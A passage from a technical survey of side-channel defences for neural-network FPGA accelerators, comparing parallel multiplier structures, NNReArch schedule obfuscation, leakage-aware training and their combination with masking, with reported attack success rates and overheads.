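| Original, all three networks | – | Over 96% | Below 1.5 |
| New, LeNet-5 | 6 | About 24% | Above 45 |
| New, VGG-16 and MobileNet | 8 to 32 | Under 4.5% | 100 to 130 |

The attack's average success rate fell from 97.13 to 5.46 percent. The attack ranks all 256 possible values of a weight. Zhu and colleagues took this measure from NNLeak, a 2023 attack on network weights. Random guessing would give the correct value an average rank of about 128, so the attack revealed almost nothing about the two larger networks. The one-page paper reports no attack adapted to the new structure. It also reports an 83.64 percent reduction in resources or an 83.01 percent improvement in timing, depending on the configuration, but does not make the baseline clear.

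The result fits what Brosch and colleagues found on their own FPGA, where CPA failed once eight or more elements shared an input.

However, Li and colleagues showed that the information is still there when they attacked their grid using a second device. An attacker could also use a local electromagnetic probe, although Brosch and colleagues estimate that it would have to isolate four or fewer elements on their FPGA. Parallel structure is attractive because it can also make the accelerator faster, but Zhu's results apply to only one kind of attacker.

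### Changing the schedule to hide the structure

The defences discussed so far protect a network's weights. In *NNReArch*, Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022) instead tried to hide the network's structure from an attacker with an electromagnetic probe. They used the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, an open-source design, on a PYNQ-Z1 board.

Before the accelerator runs a convolution layer, software divides the layer into blocks that fit the hardware. In the electromagnetic trace, the blocks appear as bursts of activity with pauses between them. The number and length of the bursts depend on the layer's dimensions and how the software divides it. The standard scheduling software picks the fastest division for each type of layer and uses it every time, so an attacker who has worked out one layer can recognize others of the same type.

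NNReArch splits identical layers in different ways. For the image classifier VGG-19, Luo and colleagues calculate that this raises the number of possibilities an attacker must check from 62,559 to 169,712, a factor of 2.71. The convolution layers take only 3.06 percent longer, but a computer can compare 170,000 candidates without much trouble. The total is so small because the attacker can solve one layer at a time, so the possibilities for different layers add up instead of multiplying.

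A more secure mode makes some layers' power traces look like those of other layers. For example, a layer with 256 input and output channels and images 14 pixels wide needs as many multiplications as one with 128 channels and images 28 pixels wide. After the researchers added a delay of about 0.35 milliseconds to each pause, the two layers' traces looked the same. Disguising eight of VGG-19's 16 convolution layers increased their running time by 15.4 percent.

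A perfect imitation would remove information from this signal, not just make the attacker search longer. But Luo and colleagues judged the likeness by inspecting the traces and did not try to attack the disguised network. A trained model might detect smaller differences, as Ahmadi and colleagues showed with NeurObfuscator. Someone watching the memory bus would also see that the two layers read different amounts of data.

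### Training a network to leak less

A supplier can try to train a network to leak less. Meyers reports in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators* that such training made the reconstruction of input images about 66 percent less successful. Meyers and co-workers also showed that a dishonest supplier can train a network to leak more.

Training adjusts weights by calculating how a small change in each one would affect the result. Nobody has a formula for how a weight affects the power draw of a real chip, so the researchers first trained a second network to predict the power trace from an image and a set of weights. They then trained the image classifier both to label digits correctly and to keep the predicted trace the same for every image.

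To gather examples with many different weights, they had to run the accelerator in a mode that streams the weights in from memory. Meyers reports separate results for this mode:

| Accelerator on a ZCU104 board | Recovered digits that a classifier recognized | Structural similarity to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Weights built into the circuit | 65.75% | 0.56 |
| Weights streamed from memory | 38.70% | 0.34 |
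| Weights streamed, with the new training | 22.07% | 0.25 |

The 66 percent reduction compares the last row with the first. More than half of the improvement came from streaming the weights, which adds activity that hides some of the signal. Compared with ordinary training on the same accelerator, the new training reduced the attack's success by 43 percent. The method is still worthwhile, because it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point and needs no extra circuitry or running time.

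An attacker would still recognize more than twice as many digits as by guessing. The researchers tested the defence against the attack they had trained it to resist, so an attacker with a different sensor or a different analysis of the traces might find leakage that was absent from the predicted traces. Meyers calls the method "not a standalone solution".

### Adding these defences to masking

Hiding and masking should work well together in principle, because masking forces the attacker to combine noisy measurements and hiding makes those measurements noisier or harder to find. Researchers could test the combination against two existing higher-order attacks on neural networks, one by Dubey's team on MaskedNet and one by Mehta's team on the rebuilt ModuloNET. Both had already been carried out when Brosch and colleagues wrote that no such attack was known.

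Shuffling is the only defence in this group that anyone has added to a masked neural-network accelerator and measured. Dubey and colleagues did this in 2021 but did not run a second-order test on the shuffled version. Puškáč and colleagues use a form of masking inside their shuffling routine to protect the shuffled order, not the weights. They leave combining hiding with masked arithmetic to future work.

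Brosch and colleagues suggest masking as an extra layer of protection for parallel accelerators against attackers with a local probe, but they did not build it. Zhu and colleagues present their structure as an alternative to masking. The masked designs are not meant to hide the network's structure. NNReArch would fill that gap, but Luo and colleagues tested it only on an unmasked accelerator.

Random skipping seems to combine poorly with masking. Masks would hide the values but not which multiplications the device performs, so the skipping pattern could remain visible. Leakage-aware training might also add little to masking that works, because the average power draw would no longer depend on the image. It could still help where masking fails, such as on a hot chip, but Meyers reports no experiment with a masked network.
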